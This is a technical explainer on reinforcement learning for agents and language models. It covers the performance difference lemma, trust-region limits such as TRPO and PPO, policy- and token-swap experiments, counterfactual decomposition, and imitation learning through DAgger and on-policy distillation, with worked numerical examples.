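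In the two-room example, L assigns 0.36 to the choice of room, as before, because the agent always passes through the entrance. But it weights the improvements inside the rooms by how often the agent used to visit each one, which gives 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.26. The predicted gain is therefore 0.62, while the true gain is 0.50. The error of −0.12 is the interaction term.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, writes this error in general form. In the notation used here, it is

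1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ [d₁(s) − d₀(s)] Σₐ π₁(a|s) adv₀(s, a)

Like the interaction term from demography, it multiplies a change in visits by a change in behaviour, but it measures behaviour by advantages instead of immediate rewards. The two terms can therefore differ when an action brings rewards later. For the robot, the substitute predicts a gain of 0.125 cans per step instead of the true 0.083, because a robot that always recharges has a low battery less often than in the old data.

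*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives the error for a language model in terms of probability ratios. Each token contributes the change in its own ratio multiplied by the change in the combined ratio of all later tokens. If we treat the two-room task as a two-token answer, with the room as the first token and the action as the second, the paper's formula also gives an overestimate of 0.12.

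Maximising the substitute can ruin a policy, although an overestimate of this size does no harm when the policy improves anyway. Suppose the agent has only two actions inside the rooms, one that works only in the easy room and one that works only in the hard room. Suppose also that its network is too simple to act differently in the two rooms, so it uses the hard-room action with the same probability in both. The old policy uses that action 20% of the time, which gives the same success rates as before, 0.8 and 0.2, and a score of 0.32.

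Maximising the substitute sends the agent to the easy room every time, because the old policy does better there. It also makes the agent use the hard-room action every time, because 80% of the old visits were to the hard room. Either change alone would raise the success rate to 80%. The substitute adds both gains to the old success rate, which gives a predicted success rate of 128%. The actual success rate is zero, because the agent always enters the easy room and then takes the action that works only in the hard room.

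A richer network would avoid this failure. If an agent can choose freely in every state and knows the advantages exactly, taking the best action everywhere can't lower its return, because every term in the lemma is zero or positive. But real agents have to estimate advantages from data, and *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (Sandhu and Parr, 2026) describes how that goes wrong. The estimates can be poor in states that the old policy rarely visits, so the update may pick bad actions there. Those actions would hardly matter if the states stayed rare, but changes elsewhere in the policy may lead the agent to them all the time. The lecture slides *Approximate Policy Iteration And Performance Difference Lemma* illustrate a version in which the agent oscillates between two policies, because the data from each are misleading about the states that the other visits.

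### Limiting each step

In the example with the simple network, a smaller update would have helped. Taking a fraction e of the full step gives a score of 0.32 + 0.96e − 1.28e². The score peaks at 0.50 when e is 0.375, falls back to 0.32 when e is 0.75, and reaches zero at the full step. The predicted gain grows in proportion to the step size and the error grows with the square of the step size, so a small enough step in a direction with a positive predicted gain always helps.

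Conservative policy iteration, the method that Kakade and Langford proposed, is based on this. It first finds a policy π′ that looks better on the old states, then mixes a little of it into the old policy:

π₁(a|s) = (1 − α) π₀(a|s) + α π′(a|s)

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the size of the step. Let M be the average advantage of π′ over the old policy's states, and let ε be the largest size, positive or negative, that its average advantage takes in any single state. Then

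J₁ − J₀ ≥ α/(1 − γ) × [M − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α))]

The first part is the predicted gain, and the second is the most that changed situations can subtract from it. The proof shows why this penalty is small when α is small. At each step, the agent follows π′ with probability α. The prediction for that action can be wrong only if the agent also followed π′ at an earlier step and so reached a state it would otherwise have missed. An error therefore requires two departures from the old policy, and the chance of both is roughly proportional to α².

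Mixing policies is awkward for neural networks, since it means keeping the old ones. Schulman and colleagues extended the bound to any pair of policies:

J₁ ≥ L(π₁) − 4εγD² / (1 − γ)²

In this version, ε is the largest absolute value of any advantage, and D is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state. That distance is half the sum of |π₁(a|s) − π₀(a|s)| over all actions, which is the amount of probability that has moved. The right-hand side equals J₀ at the old policy, so any update that raises it above J₀ is certain to improve the true return.

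At γ = 0.99, however, the penalty is 39,600εD², and Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that following the theory would make the steps very small. Their practical method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), maximises L while keeping the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over the old states below a limit δ. This divergence also measures how far two distributions differ. In each state, it is the sum of π₀(a|s) log[π₀(a|s)/π₁(a|s)] over actions. The policies within the limit form the trust region, where L should still be roughly right.

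Using an average here makes sense, because Achiam proved that the average change in choices limits the change in situations:

½ Σₛ |d₁(s) − d₀(s)| ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × (average total variation distance over the old states)

With γ = 0.99, moving 0.1% of the action probability in each state can shift at most 9.9% of the visits. This bound is loose, but it lets a developer limit changes in visited states without measuring them. Some methods penalise those changes directly, including as a guard against reward hacking. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) uses bounds of this kind to show that a TRPO step can lower the return, but only by a limited amount that depends on δ.

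For language models, Qi and colleagues prove a bound that needs no discounting:

J₁ − J₀ ≥ predicted gain − 2ξT(T − 1)D²

Here T is the length of the answer in tokens, ξ is the largest possible size of the reward, and D is again the largest total variation distance in any state. For the agent with the simple network, T is 2, ξ is 1 and D is 0.8e, so the gain is at least 0.96e − 2.56e². This guarantees an improvement for any e below 0.375, although every step below 0.75 improves the score.

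The guarantee disappears in a long answer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, consider an answer of 4,096 tokens in which the divergence at each token is at most 0.0001. The classical bound allows the substitute to be wrong by 1,677, although the reward can't exceed 1. Their own bounds reduce this to between 4 and 8, which is still too large to guarantee anything in this example.

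Developers take much larger steps than the theory permits. Sandhu and Parr calculate that a guarantee at γ = 0.99 would require moving less than a quarter of a percent of the probability in any state. They report that *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) steers its updates towards policies that differ by up to 46%. Muesli still works well on Atari games. The bounds assume that every state is as bad as the worst one and that every change in situations does as much harm as possible, which is seldom true. They explain why limiting steps helps, but are a poor guide to how large the steps should be.

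Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the most common method for language models, and its variant GRPO use an even rougher limit. They remove the incentive to change a token's probability further once the ratio between its new and old probabilities leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Qi and colleagues argue that this ratio is a poor measure of how much the model has changed. If a rare token goes from 0.01% to 1%, the ratio is 100 and PPO intervenes, though hardly any probability has moved. If a common token falls from 99% to 80%, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO allows it, though 19% of the probability has moved and the model may now write quite different text. Their replacement limits how much probability moves, and training with it was more stable and reached higher scores.

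Changing a token can alter only the states after it, so earlier choices can affect more situations. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore sets tighter limits on changes early in an answer and relaxes them towards the end.

Some methods limit their step size automatically. In success conditioning, a model learns to imitate those of its own attempts that succeeded. Russo proves that, done exactly, this maximises the substitute within a trust region whose size depends on the data, and that it can't make the policy worse. But it may barely change the policy. If two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and a policy picks them equally often, one round raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%. The proof doesn't cover networks that can't copy the successful actions exactly, but imitation would still have helped the agent with the simple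 network. Half of its successes came from each room, so after imitating them it would pick each room and each action half the time and score 0.50.

Sandhu and Parr propose changing the training data instead of restricting the policy. Their method holds the main policy fixed until the value estimates have settled, while a second policy explores the states that the main policy's next version is likely to visit. On Atari games and simulated control tasks, this matched or beat standard PPO while updating the main policy in much larger steps. The method still has to limit how quickly the exploring policy changes, since that policy also learns from states it has only just begun to visit.

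## Measuring the split by swapping policies and starting points

Sandhu and Parr's method sends out a second policy because the main policy's own data hardly cover the states it will meet next. Anyone who wants to explain a gain after training has a similar gap to fill. The records cover the old policy in its own states and the new policy in its own, but two of the four scores in the two-room example require each policy to act in the other's states. A researcher can measure those scores by putting the policies there:

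1. Run the old policy many times and save the state at a chosen point, such as the door of the room. Do the same with the new policy.
2. Start the old policy from both sets of saved states and let it finish. Then do the same with the new policy.
3. Average the final scores for each of the four combinations.

| | From states the old policy reached | From states the new policy reached |
|---|---|---|
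| Old policy acts | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| New policy acts | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The situations change across each row, and the choices change down each column. The experiment can also provide the new policy's missing success rate in the second corner of the hard room.

In a longer task, the policy that takes over makes all the later choices, so it also determines the later situations. The swap then separates what happened before the handover from what happened after it. To see where the gain arises, a researcher can move the handover one step at a time. Let J(k) be the expected return when the new policy takes the first k actions and the old policy takes the rest. J(0) is the old policy's return, and J(k) approaches the new policy's return as k grows. Numbering the steps from zero, each later handover adds

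J(k + 1) − J(k) = γᵏ × (average old-policy advantage of the new policy's action at step k)

Adding up these differences gives the performance difference lemma. In the two-room task, the differences again add up to 0.36 at the entrance and 0.14 inside the rooms.

### Resets and old records

The design requires returning the environment to a saved state, which is impossible when the environment is a real patient. It is easy for a language model without tools, because the state is text that a researcher can paste in. If the model has tools, the researcher also needs a copy of the machine, because the text alone won't restore a deleted file.

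The researcher places the policies in their starting states, so the two don't have to visit the same states on their own. But a policy may act erratically in states far from its usual ones, and its low score there, though real, may have little to do with how it performs in normal use.

Without resets, a researcher can try to reweight old records. Suppose the old policy left records of 100 attempts: 20 in the easy room with 16 successes, and 80 in the hard room with 16 successes. The new policy takes the working action 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as often in the easy room and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as often in the hard room. Counting each success that many times gives

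16 × 1.125 + 16 × 2.5 = 58

successes per 100 attempts, which is the score of 0.58 for the new policy in the old states. The same method turns the new policy's records into the 0.68.

This only works if the recorded policy sometimes took every action that the other policy would take. In the second corner of the hard room, the old policy never took the working action, so it recorded no successes to reweight. The estimate is therefore zero, even if the new policy would succeed every time. Long tasks are also a problem because the weights multiply across steps. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of about 13,800, so a few records can determine the estimate. A late handover helps because only the actions after it need weights.

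### Game agents in unfamiliar states

Researchers were placing game-playing agents in unfamiliar states well before they swapped tokens in language models. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) used Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man in which the player scores by covering line segments on a grid while avoiding five enemies. Witty and colleagues called a state on-policy if the trained agent is likely enough to reach it when playing by itself, off-policy if only some other way of playing would reach it, and unreachable if no way of playing leads there from the normal start. The rules of the game still apply to unreachable states.

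To create off-policy states, they had the agent take over from a human player or from a differently trained agent, which they called an agent swap. They also made the agent take 10 or 20 random actions. To create unreachable states, they rebuilt the game so that they could remove enemies, move the player or fill in some of the 88 segments before play began.

The agents performed poorly. In one example, filling in a single segment brought the agent closer to finishing the level but cut its reward roughly tenfold. When a few segments were already filled, or the player was in a random place, agents often stood still and lost without covering a single segment. The agents also overestimated future reward in both off-policy and unreachable states.

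A low score could also mean that the states are hard. To check this, Witty and colleagues trained separate agents on each modified game. Those trained with random starting places reached 90% of the normal score, and those trained with filled segments reached 77%. The states were therefore playable, and the original agents were making bad choices in them. The check can't rule out hard states in the games with fewer enemies, where the specially trained agent reached only 14%. For agent swaps, the four-way design has a simpler check: letting the other agent play on from the same state.

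More varied training helped most. An agent that began each training episode with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much reward from human starts and in the modified games. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a similar result for agents trained from 40 starting states and tested from 40 new ones. Agents with more varied stored experience did better from the new states, including unreachable ones, although all the agents scored about the same during training. Agents with similar scores in their usual states can therefore act very differently elsewhere.

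### Swapping single tokens

Researchers can swap policies at any token of a language model's output. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, did this with the base model Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. One, SimpleRL, was trained with a method that keeps it close to the base model. The other was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that allows larger changes. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 American math competition problems, the base model solves 8.2%, SimpleRL 25.5% and the DAPO model 44.8%.

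They first measured how far the models' choices differed. At each position in the trained models' own answers, they compared the trained model's next-token probabilities, p, with the base model's, q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. JS is zero when the two distributions are the same and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. It was close to zero at over 83% of positions for DAPO and over 98% for SimpleRL. These figures ignore the less likely tokens, so they could miss small differences, but estimates of the full distributions showed a similar pattern.

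Even where the models clearly differed, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Training had mostly reordered tokens that were already likely under the base model.

The swap experiment, which Meng and colleagues call cross-sampling, builds an answer one token at a time:

1. Both models compute their probabilities for the next token, given the text so far.
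2. If the divergence is above a threshold, the trained model supplies the token. Otherwise, the base model does.
3. The token joins the text, and both models continue from there.

In the reverse version, the trained model writes most of the answer and the base model supplies the tokens where the two diverge.

| Test | Trained model | Tokens supplied by | Changed tokens per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
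|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Trained model | 38 (3.86%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base model | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Trained model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Trained model | 13 (1.53%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base model | 31 (4.73%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
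| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Trained model | 230 (6.47%) | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base model | 181 (9.89%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

The counts leave out swaps that made no difference because both models had drawn the same token. In the first row, the trained model supplied about 75 tokens per answer, and 38 of them changed the text.

A few changed choices can therefore lead to texts that the base model can complete correctly. It could already write nearly all of a correct solution, but it tended to make a wrong choice somewhere. The positions of the changes also matter. When Meng and colleagues inserted DAPO's tokens at random positions, accuracy rose much more slowly.

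### What the token swaps leave mixed together

The base model writes 96% of the tokens, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the gain comes from changed situations. The few substituted tokens can determine the course of the whole output, since each one shapes every later situation. The trained model also keeps substituting tokens, so the base model never has to handle the later divergent positions by itself.

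Meng and colleagues come closer to a clean handover when they limit the number of tokens they substitute from the trained model, after which the base model finishes alone. The first few substitutions already helped, but accuracy kept rising smoothly as the limit increased. Better early situations therefore helped the base model, but it needed further substitutions to match the trained model.

The number of substitutions also depends on the rule for choosing which tokens to replace. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares several such rules. All of them could bring the base model up to the trained model's accuracy, but a rule based on the change in a token's log probability needed the fewest replacements.

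Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, separated the first token from the later ones. They used 120 AIME problems and a smaller base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, whose accuracy reinforcement learning had raised from 10.0% to 19.3%. They replaced the base model's token with the trained model's only where the two models' most likely tokens differed, about 4% of positions. This raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%, or 90.5% of the gain. Its answers also grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, close to the trained model's 6,500, so the replacements had changed much more than a few words.

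All of these mixed answers began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Zhang and colleagues then forced the base model to start with that word and let it write the rest. Accuracy rose to 13.2%. This is close to a pure situation effect, since only the starting text changed, not the policy. The forced opening accounts for 3.2 of the 9.3 points gained.

Later replacements added another 5.2 points. Part of that gain could have come from picking a likely token instead of sampling at random, so Zhang and colleagues also tried the base model's own most likely token at the positions where the models disagreed. That added only 1.5 points beyond the effect of the opening, so most of the later gain depended on the trained model's choices.

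Copying the trained model's habits also failed to produce the benefit. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer before checking its work, while the base model hardly ever does. Inserting "Wait" at fixed kinds of position in the base model's answers lowered its accuracy to 4.5%. The word presumably helps when there is something to check but otherwise interrupts sound reasoning.

The 3.2 points are only one measure of the opening's effect. Zhang and colleagues did not separate the effect of the later choices from their interaction with the opening. That would also require the trained model to continue from the base model's openings, giving the fourth score.

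A mixed model can also do things that neither of its parts does. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of problems at least once, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance, but its lead over the trained model probably isn't. Token swapping creates a third policy, whose score need not correspond to any of the four in the table.

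### Taking over from a different model

How well a model continues another model's text may depend on how closely related the two models are. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025), Qwen3-1.7B gained no more from partial solutions by the far larger Qwen3-235B than from those by other models. Continuing the text is easier for the base model in a token-swap experiment, because the tokens come from a trained version of the same model, and training changed its predictions at only a few positions.

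Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, did find large gains from starting in situations another model had produced. Their agents worked through series of linked tasks, such as purchases that had to fit together, and a second model took over partway through with the full history. In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B scored nearly 50 points more than Qwen3.5-4B when each worked alone. When the small model took over from the large one, it scored about 35 points more than with its own history. Stronger models generally did worse when they took over from weaker ones.

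Some of this is inherited, because the stronger model had made better purchases. But a weaker version of the pattern remained when Choi and colleagues compared only runs with the same successes and failures in every earlier session. The small model also started to behave like the large one, for example by mentioning checks more often. Its policy had not changed, so this is by definition a situation effect, even though an observer would see better choices. The text so far gives a language model examples of how to act as well as facts about the task.

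Separating the facts from the examples is hard. When Choi and colleagues replaced the large model's history with summaries, the small model's average score over three kinds of task fell from 28.6 to 14.7. The summaries may have removed useful facts, useful examples or both.

### The effect of a single action

The same approach can explain the effect of a single action in a recorded episode. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues used a simulator of sepsis treatment also used in *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023). In each round, an AI recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician can override it. In their main example, the treatment fails, but they estimate that it would have had an 82% chance of succeeding if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given a drug to raise blood pressure instead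 of mechanical ventilation.

The different treatment would have affected the patient directly, and it would also have changed what the clinician and the AI did next. To separate the two, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three versions of the episode:

- Y₀ is the recorded outcome, a failure, which counts as 0.
- Y₁ is the expected outcome if the clinician gives the other treatment and everything else follows from that. It is 0.82.
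- M is the expected outcome if the patient gets the original treatment at step 10, but the clinician and the AI then act as they would have acted after the other one. It is 0.374.

The part that passes through later actions is M − Y₀ = 0.374, or 45.6% of the total. The part that passes through the patient's state is Y₁ − M = 0.446, or the remaining 54.4%.

Let W be the outcome of giving the new treatment while keeping all later actions as recorded. W − Y₀ measures the second part directly, but M − Y₀ and W − Y₀ both start from the recorded episode, so they needn't add up to the whole effect. The two-room example had the same problem. For instance, a new drug may help only if the doctors also adjust the later treatment. In a separate test in a simulated grid world, the two direct measurements did not add up to the whole effect.

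Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore measure the second part in reverse. They start from the fully changed episode and undo the treatment's effect on the patient's state, while the later actions stay changed. This changes the outcome by M − Y₁ = −0.446. Subtracting that from the first part makes M cancel:

(M − Y₀) − (M − Y₁) = Y₁ − Y₀

The parts now always add up, but only because the method has chosen an order, with actions first and states second.

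These parts also differ from a choice effect and a situation effect. The clinician and the AI follow the same policies throughout, so after step 10 neither one's probability of choosing a given action in a given state changes. Their later actions change only because the patient's condition does.

The split also depends on whose action the researcher changes. In the grid world, a language model gives instructions to two agents that fetch objects. Making one agent pick up a green object instead of a pink one affected the reward partly through the environment. Making the language model ask for the green object had the same total effect, but entirely through later actions, because the language model can't move anything itself.

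### Replaying the same luck

The four-way swap compares averages over many runs, so chance events can differ from run to run. A question about one patient is harder, because the imagined episode has to keep the same chance events as the real one. Triantafyllou and colleagues treat each event as a fixed function of its causes and a hidden random number. They work out which random numbers fit the recorded episode, then replay it with those numbers and a different action.

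Records don't determine these functions. Suppose two drugs each cure half of all patients, and one patient took the first and wasn't cured. If the same patients respond to both drugs, the second would also have failed. If the second cures exactly the patients the first doesn't, it would have worked. The cure rates are the same in both cases, so we can't tell which case holds from records of one drug per patient.

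Two assumptions fill this gap. The hidden random numbers must be independent of each other, and they must satisfy noise monotonicity. Noise monotonicity means that each variable's possible values have a fixed order, and a higher random number never gives a value lower in that order, whatever the earlier state and action were. With the two drugs, this implies that the same half of patients respond to both, which could easily be false for real drugs.

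Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated the sepsis experiments with five other randomly chosen orders to check how much the choice of order matters, and the average percentages led to similar conclusions. This check doesn't test whether any such order exists. In the grid world, they could calculate the true effects because they had designed the random events, and those effects fell within the error bars of their estimates.

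## Training on one set of states and acting in another

The Amidar agents of Witty and colleagues played badly when researchers put them in states they had rarely seen in training. An agent can also reach such states through its own actions. If it learns from someone else's behaviour, it trains on the states that person reaches, but when it acts alone, its own policy determines which states it reaches.

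State-distribution shift is the difference between how often each state comes up in training and how often it comes up in use. A change in the environment can cause it, such as a new layout for a road that an agent learned to drive on. In this section the environment stays the same, and the shift arises only because the agent acts under a different policy from the one that produced the data. The two causes need different remedies, because new recordings of a good driver will cover a new road layout but not the places where only a bad driver ends up.

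### Why an imitator's mistakes compound

In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a learner trains to predict what an expert did in each recorded state. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that this approach breaks the standard supervised learning assumption that training and test examples come from the same distribution. The learned policy's actions influence its later inputs, so one error can lead to more.

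Suppose a car learns to follow a road from recordings of a driver who never leaves it. At each step on the road, the car has a 0.1% chance of a mistake that puts it on the verge. No recording shows the verge, so the car hasn't learned how to get back and stays there. On average, it spends about 4.9 steps on the verge in a 100-step trip and 18.8 in a 200-step trip. Doubling the trip nearly quadruples the time on the verge, because the car has twice as many chances to make a mistake and each mistake lasts about twice as long. A car that got back on the road after one step would average only 0.1 and 0.2 steps on the verge for the same two trips.

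Ross and Bagnell proved a general bound of this kind, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. Let J be the expected total cost over T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and let ε be the learner's average error rate in the expert's states. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

For the car on a trip of 100 steps, the bound is 10. The expected cost can be that high if all the mistakes fall on the first step. An average error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps then means a 10% chance of a mistake at the start, and each mistake there adds 100 to the cost.

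The growth can be linear if the learner is accurate in the states it reaches itself. Let ε′ be its error rate there, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε′

In the proof, the learner acts first and the expert finishes, and the handover moves one step later at a time, as in the policy swaps above. Each extra step under the learner's control adds at most u times the learner's chance of a mistake at that step, and there are T such steps.

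With ε′ at 0.1%, the bound over 100 steps is 0.1 if the expert can undo a mistake with a penalty of 1, and 0.5 if the penalty is 5. If nobody can get the car off the verge, u is 100 and the bound is 10 again. The learner's accuracy in the states it reaches itself therefore improves the bound only where someone could repair its mistakes.

### Asking the expert about the learner's states

To be accurate in its own states, the learner needs advice about places the expert never goes. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method that Ross and colleagues proposed for this:

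1. The expert performs the task. The program records each state and the expert's action there, and trains a first policy on these pairs.
2. The learned policy performs the task, mistakes included, and the program records the states it visits.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action it would have taken.
4. The program adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains the next policy on the whole collection.
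5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the developer keeps the policy that does best in a separate test.

The expert can also take some of the actions during step 2, so that a poor early policy doesn't fill the data with states that a better one would never visit. Ross and colleagues found that letting the expert act only in the first round often worked best.

If each round collects enough data and the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT, at least one of the policies satisfies the linear bound, apart from a constant. The error rate in that bound is the best single policy's error rate on all the states collected. This rate may be high if the learner is too simple to copy the expert everywhere, and DAgger can't lower it.

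Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, with a human as the expert. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps of data, because the human's laps were all alike and rarely included a recovery. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the DAgger policy never fell off. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which gradually replaces the expert with learned policies, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from further away, so its data had no examples of getting past an obstacle from right next to it. DAgger's player got stuck too, but the expert then advised it on what to do there.

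### When plain imitation is enough

For years, these results seemed to show that imitation from fixed recordings is inherently worse over long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that this is often wrong. They studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which trains the learner to give the expert's recorded actions as high a probability as possible. Supervised fine-tuning of language models uses the same loss. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ

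reward lost ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) / n

Here R is the largest possible total reward, N is the number of policies the learner could choose from, and n is the number of complete demonstrations. The length of the task doesn't appear in the bound, so with a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the learner loses at most 1.4% of R whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. This figure is only an illustration, because a neural network has far more than a million possible settings. If every step can bring a reward of 1, R equals the number of steps and the bound grows linearly with that number, as in DAgger's guarantee.

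The proof uses the chance that the learner departs from the expert at least once in a whole run. Both are in the same states until the first departure, so this chance is the same whether the learner or the expert is acting, and the change of distribution doesn't increase it. Foster and colleagues show that the chance shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the demonstrations.

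The quadratic bound is still correct, but the car example assumed that the error rate stayed at 0.1% when the trip doubled. The error rate per step would normally fall, because recordings of longer trips contain more examples of staying on the road, and a car that uses the same network at every step can learn from all of them.

The result depends on several conditions. The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly. That was almost certainly false in the racing game, where the steering was a weighted sum of the colour values in an image of 25 by 19 pixels. The learner must also use the same parameters throughout the task. If it has a separate policy for each step, longer recordings don't give each policy more examples, so the quadratic growth can return and DAgger has an advantage.

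An expert that acts partly at random, such as a language model that samples its tokens, is harder to copy. The guaranteed loss shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of demonstrations, and with rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues prove that asking the expert for advice during training can't remove this requirement in general either. If the only reward is for a correct final answer, the guarantee again doesn't depend on the task's length.

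In their experiments, lengthening a simulated walking task and an Atari game didn't increase the share of reward the imitator lost. The results for simple text generation were mostly similar, though less clear. So the case for training in the learner's own states depends less on the length of the task alone than on whether the learner can fully copy its expert. A small language model learning from a large one usually can't.

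### Where the states and the signal come from

A language model trained on other people's text meets the same problem, which researchers call exposure bias. During training, each token follows a correct text, but in use it follows whatever the model has written, including its errors. Developers can decide separately whose text the model trains on and what tells it how to change. Nie classifies the common methods by these two decisions:

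| Method | Source of the states | Source of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Fixed dataset | The dataset's own tokens |
| Offline distillation | Teacher's text | Teacher's tokens or probabilities |
| On-policy distillation | Student's text | Teacher's probabilities or continuations |
| Reinforcement learning | Current policy's attempts | Reward |
| DAgger | Learner's attempts | Expert's actions |

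Distillation trains one model, the student, to behave like another, the teacher. On-policy distillation is close to DAgger, since the student writes an answer and the teacher assesses every token of it in context. In a common version, each token gets an advantage of

log π_teacher(token | text so far) − log π_student(token | text so far)

If the student gave its token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher would have given it 0.9, the advantage is about +0.6. Reinforcement learning with a single reward per answer can't distinguish good tokens from bad ones in this way.

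On-policy distillation is now widespread. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models trained partly with it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reproduces Qwen3's finding that the method matches reinforcement learning on reasoning tests at a fraction of the cost.

### Nie's damaged teacher

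Nie's experiment, in which a student outscored its damaged teacher, tests whether the source of the states matters by itself, though only on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the student also scored slightly higher than the base model that both came from, with 46.6% against 44.8%.

The student might have scored well because it stayed close to the base model. A control provides partial evidence against this. A student of an undamaged teacher matched its teacher's score of 51.2%, so the procedure can move a student well beyond the base model. Nie also measured how far each model's text had drifted from the base model's, and found almost the same drift for the damaged teacher (0.01093) and its student (0.01092). But this measure only compares the words used, and drift was about the same for the reinforcement learning run, which lost almost nothing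 on other tests.

The difference from the base model may also be noise. Nie reports no repeated runs or error bars. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests about 500 test questions and a standard error of about 2.2 points per score. The student's 1.8-point lead over the base model is smaller than that, and even its 4.6-point lead over the teacher could be due to chance.

The results also lack the most useful comparison, a student trained by the same damaged teacher on the teacher's own text. Without it, the experiment can't separate the effect of the student's states from the effect of a gentler round of training. The collapse to 4.0% when the teacher supplied only next-token probabilities may be specific to this set-up, since larger studies have trained successfully on such probabilities.

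### Whose text to teach on

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, ran the missing kind of comparison with undamaged teachers. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, and repeated every run with three random seeds. They independently varied whether the student or the teacher generated the training text, the learning rate (the size of each update), and the direction of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' token probabilities. Forward KL weights the difference between the models by the teacher's probabilities, and reverse KL weights it by the student's.

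The best scores were almost the same whether the text came from the student (72% on average) or the teacher (73%). Accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% in every combination that used forward KL, but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL, where the student's own text worked better. The student's text also helped on harder versions of the arithmetic task with either divergence, perhaps because a student departs from its teacher's path more often on hard problems. This advantage didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

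In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested an option between a fixed dataset and fully on-policy training. They had the student write all its answers once, before training, and then used the teacher to train it on those answers. The text stayed the same during training, but the student's probabilities and each token's advantage still changed. This method beat on-policy distillation in 14 of 17 teacher-student pairs and came within 2.6 points in the other three. It also made training up to 11.4 times faster.

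The advantage was larger when the two models were less similar at the start. Zhao and colleagues measured similarity as the share of each model's 64 most likely next tokens that the other also ranked in its top 64. For a Qwen3 student with 4 billion parameters and a teacher with 30 billion, the overlap was 62.5%. On competition mathematics, this student rose from 18.3% to 44.9% with on-policy distillation and to 57.4% when trained on a fixed set of its early answers, while the teacher scored 62.1%. For a pair with an overlap of 89.3%, both methods reached 74.1%.

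Zhao and colleagues suggest that a useful training state must be familiar to both models, because practice in states unfamiliar to the student won't help much in use, and the teacher's advice may be poor in states unfamiliar to it. With dissimilar models, the student's answers grew longer during on-policy distillation. Allowing longer answers lowered the results with these models, but not with similar ones. The teacher's own text worked less well than the student's early answers in both pairs where they tried it. DAgger avoids this problem when its expert is competent everywhere. A human driver knows what to do near the edge of the track, but a language model may have no good continuation for a long, confused argument that it would never have written.

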